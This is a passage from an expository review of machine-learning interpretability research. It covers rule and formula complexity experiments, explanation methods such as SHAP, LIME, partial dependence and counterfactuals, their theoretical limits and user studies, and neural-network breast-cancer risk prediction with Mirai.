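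The researchers wrote the rules by hand and varied one kind of complexity at a time: the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), or the number of times each condition was repeated (2 to 5). A new concept was a combination of conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy", that was either given a name or spelled out each time. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a recommendation would still be right after one fact about the alien changed.

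Each new concept added about six seconds to the response time in both versions. Each extra line added about one second, but this effect was statistically clear in only one version. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept than when they used a name defined separately. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

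None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so the added difficulty probably made them slower. Under a strict time limit, it might have caused errors instead. Participants took longer and made more errors when answering questions about a changed fact than when working out a recommendation. A rejected applicant asks this type of question when she wonders whether less debt would have helped.

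Based on these figures, an algorithm that penalizes each line by λ should penalize each new concept by about 6λ. That ratio applies only to concepts that are new to the reader. A doctor already knows what "sepsis" means, so using the term in a rule may save a doctor time, even though a patient would have to learn it first.

The same is true of formulas, whose length is also a poor guide to their difficulty. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, collected 334 survey responses in which people estimated the output of formulas or described their behaviour. For each type of formula, the researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people felt. They then fitted a linear model to the results:

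score = 79.1 − 0.2 × length − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × special operations − 4.5 × nested special operations

Length counts every variable, constant and operation. Special operations are those beyond basic arithmetic, such as square roots and sines. They are nested when one applies directly to another. The formula 2x + 3y + 5z has a length of 11 and five operations, none of them special, so it scores 74.4. The sine of √x has a length of only 3, but its two special operations are nested, so it scores 66.2. The model explains about half of the variation in the survey results, so it can't reliably rank formulas with similar scores, but it suggests that a long sum is easier to understand than a short formula with nested special operations.

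### Two inputs or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger set of experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Both models made the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

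The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. Those who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict, and their advantage was about 12 times its standard error. The result was similar when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing, even worse than those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but it came out the same way in both experiments.

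Understanding the model better did not lead to better decisions. For ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. In both experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted them from the odd layout. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In a fourth experiment with 800 people, the difference returned, except among those warned that the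 apartment was unusual.

These results don't necessarily contradict the pneumonia study, in which doctors could find the asthma pattern because they could read the model, since the tasks were different. The apartment participants had to judge one case after another with the weights in front of them, while a doctor reviewing the pneumonia model looks for patterns that make no medical sense. Looking for such patterns also helped the apartment researchers, who knew which apartments their model would get wrong because they could see how much it added for a bathroom. A hospital could therefore have experts review the model's components beforehand and show the doctor at the bedside only the prediction, with a warning if the patient is unusual.

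The participants were laypeople using one linear model in one domain, so experts with a familiar model may do better. More parts don't always make a model harder to understand. Lage and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people sometimes found larger models more interpretable.

Recent evidence about additive models is more limited. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested models in which the effect of one input can depend on conditions on other inputs. Twenty-five people, from novices to experts, each answered five warm-up questions about an artificial model, and 104 of the 125 answers (83.2%) were correct. This suggests that people can read graphs of such models after brief instructions, but it doesn't show how many graphs they could cope with.

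### Seven items, plus or minus two

People who design interpretable models often cite a limit of seven parts. It comes from the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Lage and colleagues mention it as a reason to expect some limit on the size of explanations, but add that only experiments can show what it is.

Miller's rule is about how much people can keep in mind, but someone using a scorecard can see it and needs to remember only the running total and the current line. Nurses at Johns Hopkins use a card with 18 items, and Lage's participants were no less accurate with ten lines than with two. The rule is more relevant when people must estimate a result without writing anything down. Participants in the apartment study did badly with eight visible weights, but the study compared only two numbers of inputs, so it can't show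 whether the limit is near seven.

It is also unclear what counts as one item. The letters CIAFBINSA are three items to someone who recognizes the CIA, FBI and NSA, and nine to someone who doesn't. Seven items is a reasonable target for rules that a doctor must apply from memory, but twelve lines is not a good reason to reject a printed scorecard.

### What many inputs cost in practice

Somebody also has to record every input. If staff type 130 factors into a form, about as many as COMPAS uses, and get each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With 18 factors the share falls to about 17%, and with three it is 3%.

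Most of these mistakes may not matter, since one factor among 130 often has little influence. A wrong age is more likely to change the prediction of a rule list with three inputs, but the defendant can spot it immediately. Copying the inputs from existing records avoids new typing errors but keeps any that the records already contain.

### Questions a computer can answer about a prediction

A computer can answer some questions about a model exactly, so people don't have to answer all of them by reading it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares model families by how difficult such questions are for a computer. The bank's scorecard illustrates four of these questions. The applicant with late payments, high debt, old accounts and several accounts in good standing had 3 points, just enough for the scorecard to predict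 default.

- *What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change to alter the prediction?* The answer is one, since she would pass with fewer late payments or with lower debt.
- *Do certain facts settle the prediction, whatever the others are?* Her late payments and debt do. They are worth 5 points, and the other facts can subtract at most 2.
- *What is the smallest set of facts that settles it?* It is these same two, because neither is enough alone.
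- *If only some facts are known, how many of the possible cases lead to default?* If the bank knows only about the late payments, there are eight combinations of the other three facts, and six of them lead to default.

In the table, "fast" means that computing time grows as a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method is fast in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

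| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these facts settle it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Smallest set that settles it | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| Number of cases | Fast | Hard | Hard |

For a linear model, the computer can rank the facts by how strongly they support the prediction and change the strongest ones first. For a tree, it can start at the leaves and work back to the first question, noting at each point how many changes are needed to reach a different result. Counting cases is hard for linear models in general but fast when the weights are small whole numbers, because the computer can add one line at a time and keep a tally of how many combinations lead to each total. The bank's card has only nine possible totals, from −2 to 6, so the tally is short.

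These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but they don't rank trees against linear models. Barceló and colleagues also find that, under some technical assumptions, identifying the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that making the members of an ensemble very small doesn't make these questions fast to answer if there are many members. Reducing the number of trees does help, because a computer can answer most of the questions by going through combinations of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 40 leaves each have 64,000 combinations, while the bank's 300 trees have 40³⁰⁰. The researchers therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This helps a computer, but a person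 may find three trees with a thousand leaves each as unreadable as the original ensemble.

Linear models are different because combining just two of them can make some questions hard to answer. One model can test whether a weighted sum is at least 1,000, and another whether it is at most 1,000. Together they test whether it is exactly 1,000, and finding numbers that add up to an exact total is a classic hard problem.

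*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) reports that a computer can quickly find the fewest changes and the smallest settling set for an additive model if each input has only a small, fixed set of possible values. If inputs can take any value in a range, this remains true for smooth curves built from simple polynomials, but not for curves computed by neural networks or boosted trees. To check whether some facts settle a prediction, the computer needs the highest and lowest points of the curves for the other inputs, which can be hard to find when a complicated function produces the curve.

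Questions about even a single tree can be hard to answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reviews results showing that a computer can quickly find a set of facts that settles a tree's prediction and in which every fact is needed. The problem becomes hard if the set only has to settle the prediction with a given probability, such as 95%. *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a language for asking questions about classifiers, proves that some questions about trees probably can't be answered efficiently even by a computer with a perfect solver for NP problems.

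A computer can quickly analyze some models that are too large for a person to understand. In a decision tree with a million leaves, for example, it can quickly find the fewest input changes that would alter a prediction, but nobody could read the whole tree. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have defined interpretability, and they point out that their results concern the worst case. A question that is hard in general may be easy to answer for a small model. With 15 yes-or-no inputs, there are only 32,768 combinations to check, while with 40 there are about a trillion. For large ensembles and neural networks, exact answers often take too much computation, which is one reason why programs that explain these models usually give approximations.

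## What explanations of a complex model can and cannot tell

Programs that explain a black box usually run it on chosen inputs, or measure how its output responds to small changes in the input, and summarise the results. The main methods test different things about the model, so their results support different conclusions. The bank's 300 trees can illustrate most of these methods.

### How the main methods work

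A partial dependence curve shows how the average prediction changes with one input. To draw the curve for debt, an analyst takes the records of 1,000 past applicants, sets everyone's debt payments to 20% of income, leaves their other facts alone, runs the trees on the altered records and averages the predictions. She repeats this at 25%, 30% and so on. Averaging can hide opposite effects. If more debt raised the risk by 10 points for tenants and lowered it by 10 points for an equal number of homeowners, the curve would be flat. The method can also create combinations that hardly exist among real applicants, such as almost no accounts but debt payments that take half of income. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this by making only small changes. For applicants whose debt payments are already between 40% and 42% of income, the program measures how the prediction changes from one end of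 that range to the other. It does the same for the other ranges and adds up the changes to form a curve.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model around a single prediction. For the applicant with the 68% vote, the program makes perhaps 1,000 copies of her record with slightly different values, runs the trees on each, and fits a linear model that gives the most weight to the copies most like her. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, write this as a search for the simple model g that minimises

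L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box, L measures how far g's outputs are from f's, π defines the neighbourhood of the case, and Ω penalises complexity. The result is a slope for each input, for instance 0.8 points of risk per extra point of debt. It depends on how different the copies are from the original. A tree's prediction stays constant until an input crosses a cut-off, so tiny changes may show no effect, while large ones blur a sharp step into a gentle slope.

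Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the inputs, and SHAP is the best-known program for computing them. It starts from a baseline, usually the average prediction, and switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's own values. Each input gets credit for the change that occurs at its turn. Since that change can depend on which inputs came earlier, the method averages over every possible order. With M inputs, the value of input i is

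φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The resulting values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, as they did in the bank's breakdown of the 68% vote. Four inputs form 16 sets, but the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

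A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would alter the prediction, such as lowering debt payments to 35% of income. A search program tries altered records until the model's decision changes, usually looking for the smallest change that works. Anyone with access to the model can check the result by running the model once on the altered record. But the explanation may omit other changes that would work equally well, and unless someone restricts the search, it may produce a change that is impossible to make, such as becoming younger.

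Saliency maps are a common way to explain a model's classification of an image. They colour each pixel according to the gradient, which is how strongly the score for a label, such as "husky", responds to a tiny change in that pixel. A related method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, so that the pixels' shares sum to the total change in the score. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such a map shows which part of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses it. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice that the map for a wrong label would look just as convincing.

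### Two rules with the same attribution

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant when its model outputs 1. Input x₁ is 1 if the applicant has late payments, and x₂ is 1 if she has high debt. One model outputs 1 only for applicants with both problems (x₁ AND x₂), and another outputs 1 for applicants with at least one (x₁ OR x₂). Both models output 1 for an applicant with both problems, (1,1), and 0 for the baseline, an applicant with neither, (0,0). The table shows how much the output changes when x₁ switches from 0 to 1.

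| Rule | Change if x₁ switches first | Change if x₁ switches second | Shapley value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

By symmetry, x₂ also gets 0.5 under both rules, so the explanations are identical even though the applicant's options differ. Under the first rule she only has to reduce her debt, because the model accepts (1,0), whereas under the second, reducing her debt achieves nothing while she still has late payments on her record. Better software would not make the explanations differ, because the inputs play the same part in each rule, and any method that divides the whole difference of 1 between them and treats equivalent inputs alike will give 0.5 to each. Counterfactuals do distinguish the rules, because reversing the decision takes one change under the first and two under the second.

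*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends far beyond toy rules. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up one curve per input, each input's value depends only on its own curve.

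Because of completeness, an attribution can fail to show how a prediction would change if an input changed. If a model has only one input, that input's attribution must equal the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose a model predicts default only from the age of an applicant's accounts, and gives one applicant a risk of 30% when the average is 20%. The age of her accounts gets +10 points whether the risk is rising, falling or flat at that age. She wants to know how her risk will change when her accounts are a year older, but the attribution only compares her current risk with the average.

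With more inputs the same thing happens. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution, and any way a model might behave near the applicant, a flexible enough class contains a model with both. Its behaviour far from her record can shift the baseline average until the attribution has the required value. If she tries to infer from the attribution whether raising an input raises or lowers the prediction, then

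specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where the two terms are her guaranteed chances of being right when the prediction rises and when it falls. Tossing a coin gives her 50% for each, which is just as good.

The theorem assumes inputs that vary continuously and models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether attributions fail this badly on the networks people actually train. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME,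 which examine only the neighbourhood of a case, did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Researchers have made the kind of inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values alone could not establish it.

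The more reliable method is to change the input and run the model again, many times if necessary. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the analyst knows a limit on how fast the output can change, roughly 20,000 runs of a model with ten inputs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. For a single input, the same formula gives five runs. The number grows quickly because ten inputs can change in many combinations.

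### Whether every explanation must be wrong

Rudin objects more generally that any explanation unable to replace the black box must be wrong somewhere. A simple model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time explains it wrongly the other 10%, and she argues that people who don't know which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

Rudin also argues that a surrogate, a simple model fitted to reproduce a black box's outputs, may use different inputs to reach the same outputs. Her example is an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, whose journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. They found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of the same dependence. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. Rudin considers it entirely possible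 that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a black box scores people by age alone, giving 8 points at age 20 and 4 points at both 30 and 40. In the data, the members of group A are 20 or 40 years old, and everyone in group B is 30. An analyst who assumes that age has a straight-line effect, and who includes group membership as an input, can fit

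score = 10 − 0.2 × age + 2 (for members of group A).

This surrogate reproduces every score in the data, yet it uses group membership and the black box doesn't. The black box's score follows a curve with age, while the surrogate uses a straight line and corrects for the difference with its group term. The two models differ only on people who are missing from the data, such as a 30-year-old in group A, to whom the surrogate gives 6 points and the black box gives 4. Anyone who can run the black box could discover the mistake by testing one such case, but the vendor of COMPAS keeps its model secret.

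An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong, so the argument that explanations must be wrong proves less than it seems to. To replace the model, an explanation would have to match it on every question, but the person asking usually has only a few. A counterfactual that someone has checked by running the model is exactly right about the change it describes, though nobody could rebuild 300 trees from it. A partial dependence curve is also exact about the average it plots, apart from sampling error. Such explanations mislead people who take them as answers to other questions.

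The bank can also partly address the point about the 10% by running both the black box and the surrogate for each applicant and withholding the explanation whenever they disagree. This would catch every difference in output, but not the more serious problem of a surrogate that matches the black box's output while using different inputs, as in the race example. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

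*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) finds no general agreement about how faithful an explanation must be to the model. Some researchers regard unfaithful explanations as misleading, while others accept approximations that help particular users understand the model well enough for a particular task. Pinto and Paquette think a useful explanation must be understandable and highly faithful, though perhaps not always perfectly so. They suggest testing both qualities at once by giving people the explanation and asking them to predict the model's output for a new case, or to pick which change to the case would alter the output.

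### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

An approximation is easier to defend if someone has measured its error. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer did this without human subjects. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. Partial dependence and ALE give a curve for each input, so the researchers predicted a new case by reading each curve at the case's value and adding the readings to the average prediction. SHAP and LIME produce numbers for single cases. To get curves from these, the researchers computed them for many training cases and averaged them over cases with similar values. They fitted nothing except the overall level, so that a good score could only come from the explanation.

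They tested the four methods on 13 real and 9 artificial data sets with four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. The score is the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the rebuilt predictor reproduces on held-out data. A predictor that matches the black box exactly gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. The table shows the average scores on the real data, first with the curves unchanged and then after a computer rescaled each curve to fit better.

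| Method | Curves unchanged | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Even SHAP missed a fifth of the variation. LIME scored low largely because its fitting procedure shrinks the slopes, which makes the curves too flat. The difference between ALE and partial dependence could be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, every method scored below zero, so the scores do depend on what the explanations contain.

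As another control, Selbæk and Hammer built curves without any explanation method, by averaging the black box's predictions over cases with similar values of an input. With rescaling, these curves scored 0.781, slightly below SHAP, ALE and partial dependence but above LIME. By this measure, a plain summary of the predictions contains most of the information in the explanations, which supports Rudin's preference for calling them summaries.

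The ranking of the methods depends on whether the inputs are related. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best summary possible with one curve per input. It misses only interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose the rule is x₁ AND x₂, and each input equals 1 half of the time. The average output is 0.25, and each curve adds 0.25 when its input is 1 and subtracts 0.25 when it is 0. Adding both curves to the average gives 0.75 for (1,1), 0.25 for (1,0) and (0,1), and −0.25 for (0,0), whereas the true outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. This captures two thirds of the variation, the most that any pair of curves can capture. For x₁ OR x₂, the same calculation gives 0.75 for (1,0) instead of 0.25, so curves for the whole model can distinguish the two rules even though the applicant's Shapley values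 could not.

On five artificial designs with independent inputs, partial dependence scored higher than SHAP every time, though only by 0.005 on average. On the 13 real data sets, SHAP scored higher on 12, with an average lead of 0.096. Inputs in real tables are nearly always related, so partial dependence runs the model on improbable combinations of values. This affects some models more than others. In an artificial design where every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.85, the partial dependence curves, before any rescaling, scored about 0.9 for the tree ensembles but only 0.54 for the neural network. An analyst can check for this problem by rescaling the curves. Rescaling should hardly improve the score if the inputs are independent, so a clear gain suggests that the problem is present.

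On the classification tasks, the researchers also compared the predictors with the actual outcomes. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP had an average AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.917 for the black boxes and 0.900 for an additive model trained on the outcomes. A plain linear model scored 0.883, so even crude models have AUCs close to these. The SHAP predictor nearly matches the additive model because both consist of one curve per input. The researchers attribute the black boxes' remaining advantage to interactions between inputs, which such curves cannot show. If a bank chose a black box for that advantage, these explanations would omit the part of the model that produced it.

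Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP hardly better than guessing, but they tested a different use of it. They used the values for a single case to predict what a change would do, whereas Selbæk and Hammer pooled the values of many cases into curves and used them to estimate the level of a prediction. Selbæk and Hammer's test is relevant to a risk manager who wants an overview of the model, and Bilodeau and colleagues' test is relevant to a rejected applicant.

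A good average score doesn't guarantee a good explanation of a particular model. Selbæk and Hammer left out one data set because partial dependence failed so badly on one of its models that the result would have dominated the averages. An analyst should therefore measure fidelity on her own model and choose the measure carefully. The researchers damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether six quality measures gave the intact versions a better score. Three of them, including the new one, did so more than 95% of the time. Two others, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, scored the damaged version as better about two-thirds of the time.

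### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen explanations disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan. One measure the researchers used was the share of top-ranked inputs that two methods had in common, so two lists of five that shared three inputs had an agreement of 0.6. Six popular methods often disagreed across four data sets and several kinds of model. The researchers then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not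 know how to decide.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because the methods measure different things. For x₁ OR x₂ at (1,1), each input has a Shapley value of 0.5, but a method based on single changes gives each input 0, because changing either one alone has no effect. Both numbers are correct. Nearly all the interviewed data scientists knew that LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares are not numerically comparable, and they worried only about conflicting rankings and signs. But signs can conflict for the same reason. SHAP can give the age of an applicant's accounts a share of +10 points while LIME gives it a negative slope, because her risk falls as the accounts get older. An analyst who decides beforehand what she wants to know can often discard one of the explanations.

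*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. But agreement is weak evidence that explanations are faithful to the model, since two methods can make the same mistake. Stability is also weak evidence, since a method can produce the same wrong ranking of the inputs every time. Liu and Udell measured stability by training models on 200 random resamples of each of 25 data sets and comparing how the explanations ranked the inputs. The rankings were more stable when the models were more accurate, and SHAP's rankings for single predictions were more stable than LIME's.

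### Explanations that the data do not determine

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis linked activity in its brain to the emotions in the pictures because it tested many points in the brain without allowing for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps, for example, can look plausible even after researchers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers. For the paper's own demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values. The classifier distinguished positive from negative reviews to some extent, presumably because random calculations still preserve some information about the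 words in a sentence.

Better statistics can remove many of these false findings. The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations may fit everything the analyst has measured. In the invented age scores, both "age, with a bend" and "age in a straight line, plus group" matched all the data. More people with the same combinations of age and group would not have shown which was right, but a 30-year-old in group A would have. Tracing circuits inside the network doesn't always help either, because the network may contain several mechanisms that could each produce the output alone.

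*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model e that answers a chosen range of questions about the black box. Its error is

error(e) = average over the questions q of D(black box's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. This supports the reply that fidelity depends on the question. But it also means that analysts must choose the questions, measure the error and report any other explanations that fit equally well, which few do. The paper also recommends repeating the analysis on networks with random weights. If the trained network gives a stronger result than all of 20 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

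### What explanations do for people's decisions

An explanation can be faithful and still not help anyone. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) asked 400 people in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them credit. A quarter of them received no explanation, and another quarter saw the model itself, a points system. For the other two groups, the algorithm was a small neural network, explained to one group with Shapley values and to the other with counterfactuals. The neural network was about as accurate as the points system. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they could change their application to get the loan. They then answered two test questions about which changes would help, and two more about the effect of other changes in their circumstances.

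| Explanation | Felt able to act (1–7) | Knew what to change (0–2) | Predicted other changes (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values felt more able to act than people without an explanation, but scored hardly any better on the test, as the AND/OR example would suggest. Shapley values did help people recognise which facts had counted for or against them, and on that test people who saw them scored higher than people who saw the points system (1.52 against 1.36). Counterfactuals helped people change their application but made them worse at predicting anything else, perhaps because they drew attention to only two inputs. The size of these differences may be specific to this case, because one of the correct answers was to ask for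 a larger loan, 3,500 euros instead of 1,500, which few people would guess without seeing the points or the threshold.

In other experiments, people make the decision themselves with a model's help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by language models. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but did not make their decisions more accurate on average. Without explanations, people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations increased how often they followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed correct ones. The paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, who found that explanations based on inputs or rules often help no more than seeing the prediction alone.

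People can rely on a model more without making better decisions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, a user follows 72 of its correct answers and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. She rejects the other 10 wrong answers, so she gets 72 + 10 = 82 questions right. With explanations, she follows 76 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and rejects the other 5 wrong ones. She now follows the model 91 times instead of 82, but gets only 76 + 5 = 81 questions right.

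Explanations do help in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether texts were deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations helped little because they contained almost no useful information people had not already used. The paper suggests observing how people decide without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they miss. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also finds that the benefit depends on the task. It recommends measuring whether people recover from the model's errors, because people's confidence and trust do not show whether they do.

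### Uses that the evidence supports

Explanations are most useful for finding problems that someone then tests directly. Suppose SHAP attributes a large share of the model's output to the applicant's postcode in 40 of a bank's 500 refusals. An analyst reruns those 40 applications with a different postcode, and 35 of them turn into approvals. She now knows from the reruns that postcode affected those 35 decisions, however reliable SHAP is. Similarly, if a saliency map highlights a text marker on a chest X-ray, an engineer can cover the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes.

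Explanations can similarly suggest scientific hypotheses. A chemist might use attributions to decide which molecules to make next, and if they are wrong, she loses some laboratory time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not apply its requirements to exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. Curves that summarise a whole model are also reasonable for an overview if the analyst has measured their fidelity and found it high.

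An explanation that shows no problem is not enough evidence that the model has none. Postcode may still affect a bank's decisions even if its share in the explanation of every refusal is close to zero, as Bilodeau and colleagues prove. The bank could check by running the model on 10,000 applications with each of 50 postcodes. That takes half a million runs, which is feasible for a tree ensemble. The check would not show whether the model infers the neighbourhood from other inputs, such as the applicant's previous addresses.

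Attributions are also a poor basis for advice to rejected applicants, even if the law accepts them as reasons for refusal. A bank giving such advice should use counterfactuals that it has checked against the model, and list several if several changes would work. There is also no good evidence that a plausible explanation shows a doctor whether a particular prediction is right. A heat map over the tumour shows at most that the network used that part of the scan, and the network may still have reached the wrong diagnosis.

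## Forecasts and diagnoses that rely on large neural networks

Neural networks perform best on many tasks whose inputs are raw measurements, including estimating breast cancer risk from X-rays and forecasting the weather. Astronomers are also considering them for making images of black holes. A radiologist who distrusts a network's heat map cannot use a scorecard of pixels instead, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. People in these fields have quite different reasons for trusting a network or refusing to.

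### Breast cancer risk from mammograms

Screening programmes want to examine women at high risk of breast cancer more often than others. Doctors can estimate the risk with a formula such as the Tyrer-Cuzick model, which uses facts like age and family history. Mirai, a neural network published in 2021, instead uses the four X-ray images from a routine screening, two of each breast, to estimate a woman's risk of developing the disease within one, two, three, four and five years.

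*Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis* describes the stages of Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. Mirai converts each of four images into a set of numbers, combines the sets and estimates the woman's established risk factors. A final layer adds some risk for each further year, so the five-year risk can never be lower than the one-year risk. The part that converts the images has about 11 million weights, and the developers trained Mirai on 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* calls Mirai largely a black box and says nobody knows why it seems to perform well.

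Mirai's performance depends on the women it is tested on. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* cites concordance indices of 0.76 to 0.81 for test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. (The concordance index extends the AUC to outcomes that occur at different times.) In a comparison by Arasu and others, which *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reviews, Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and the Tyrer-Cuzick model 0.61. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an AUC of 0.63 for 3,110 women in Mexico. For the 685 of them whose images came from one manufacturer's machines, the AUC was only 0.55, with a confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.69, so Mirai may have done no better than chance on those images or as well as it did elsewhere.

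Some of this variation reflects how far ahead the network has to predict. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, a network that performed about as well as Mirai had an AUC of 0.90 for one-year risk but 0.78 for four-year risk. Presumably many tumours that doctors find within a year are already faintly visible on the mammogram.

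The AUC a network needs depends on how it will be used. A network that helps decide who gets extra examinations only has to do better than the formula it replaces, and Mirai usually does. Using it to examine low-risk women less often is more dangerous, because a woman whose score is wrongly low might go years without a scan. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* warns that the evidence on fast-growing cancers, which matter most for that decision, is still incomplete.

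### A simpler network that compares left and right

Radiologists already compare a woman's two breasts because subtle differences between them often appear before an obvious tumour (*STA-Risk*, 2025). Donnelly and colleagues tested how much of Mirai's accuracy such differences could account for (*AsymMirai*, 2024). They kept the part of Mirai that converts images into numbers and replaced everything after it with a comparison of the left and right breasts.

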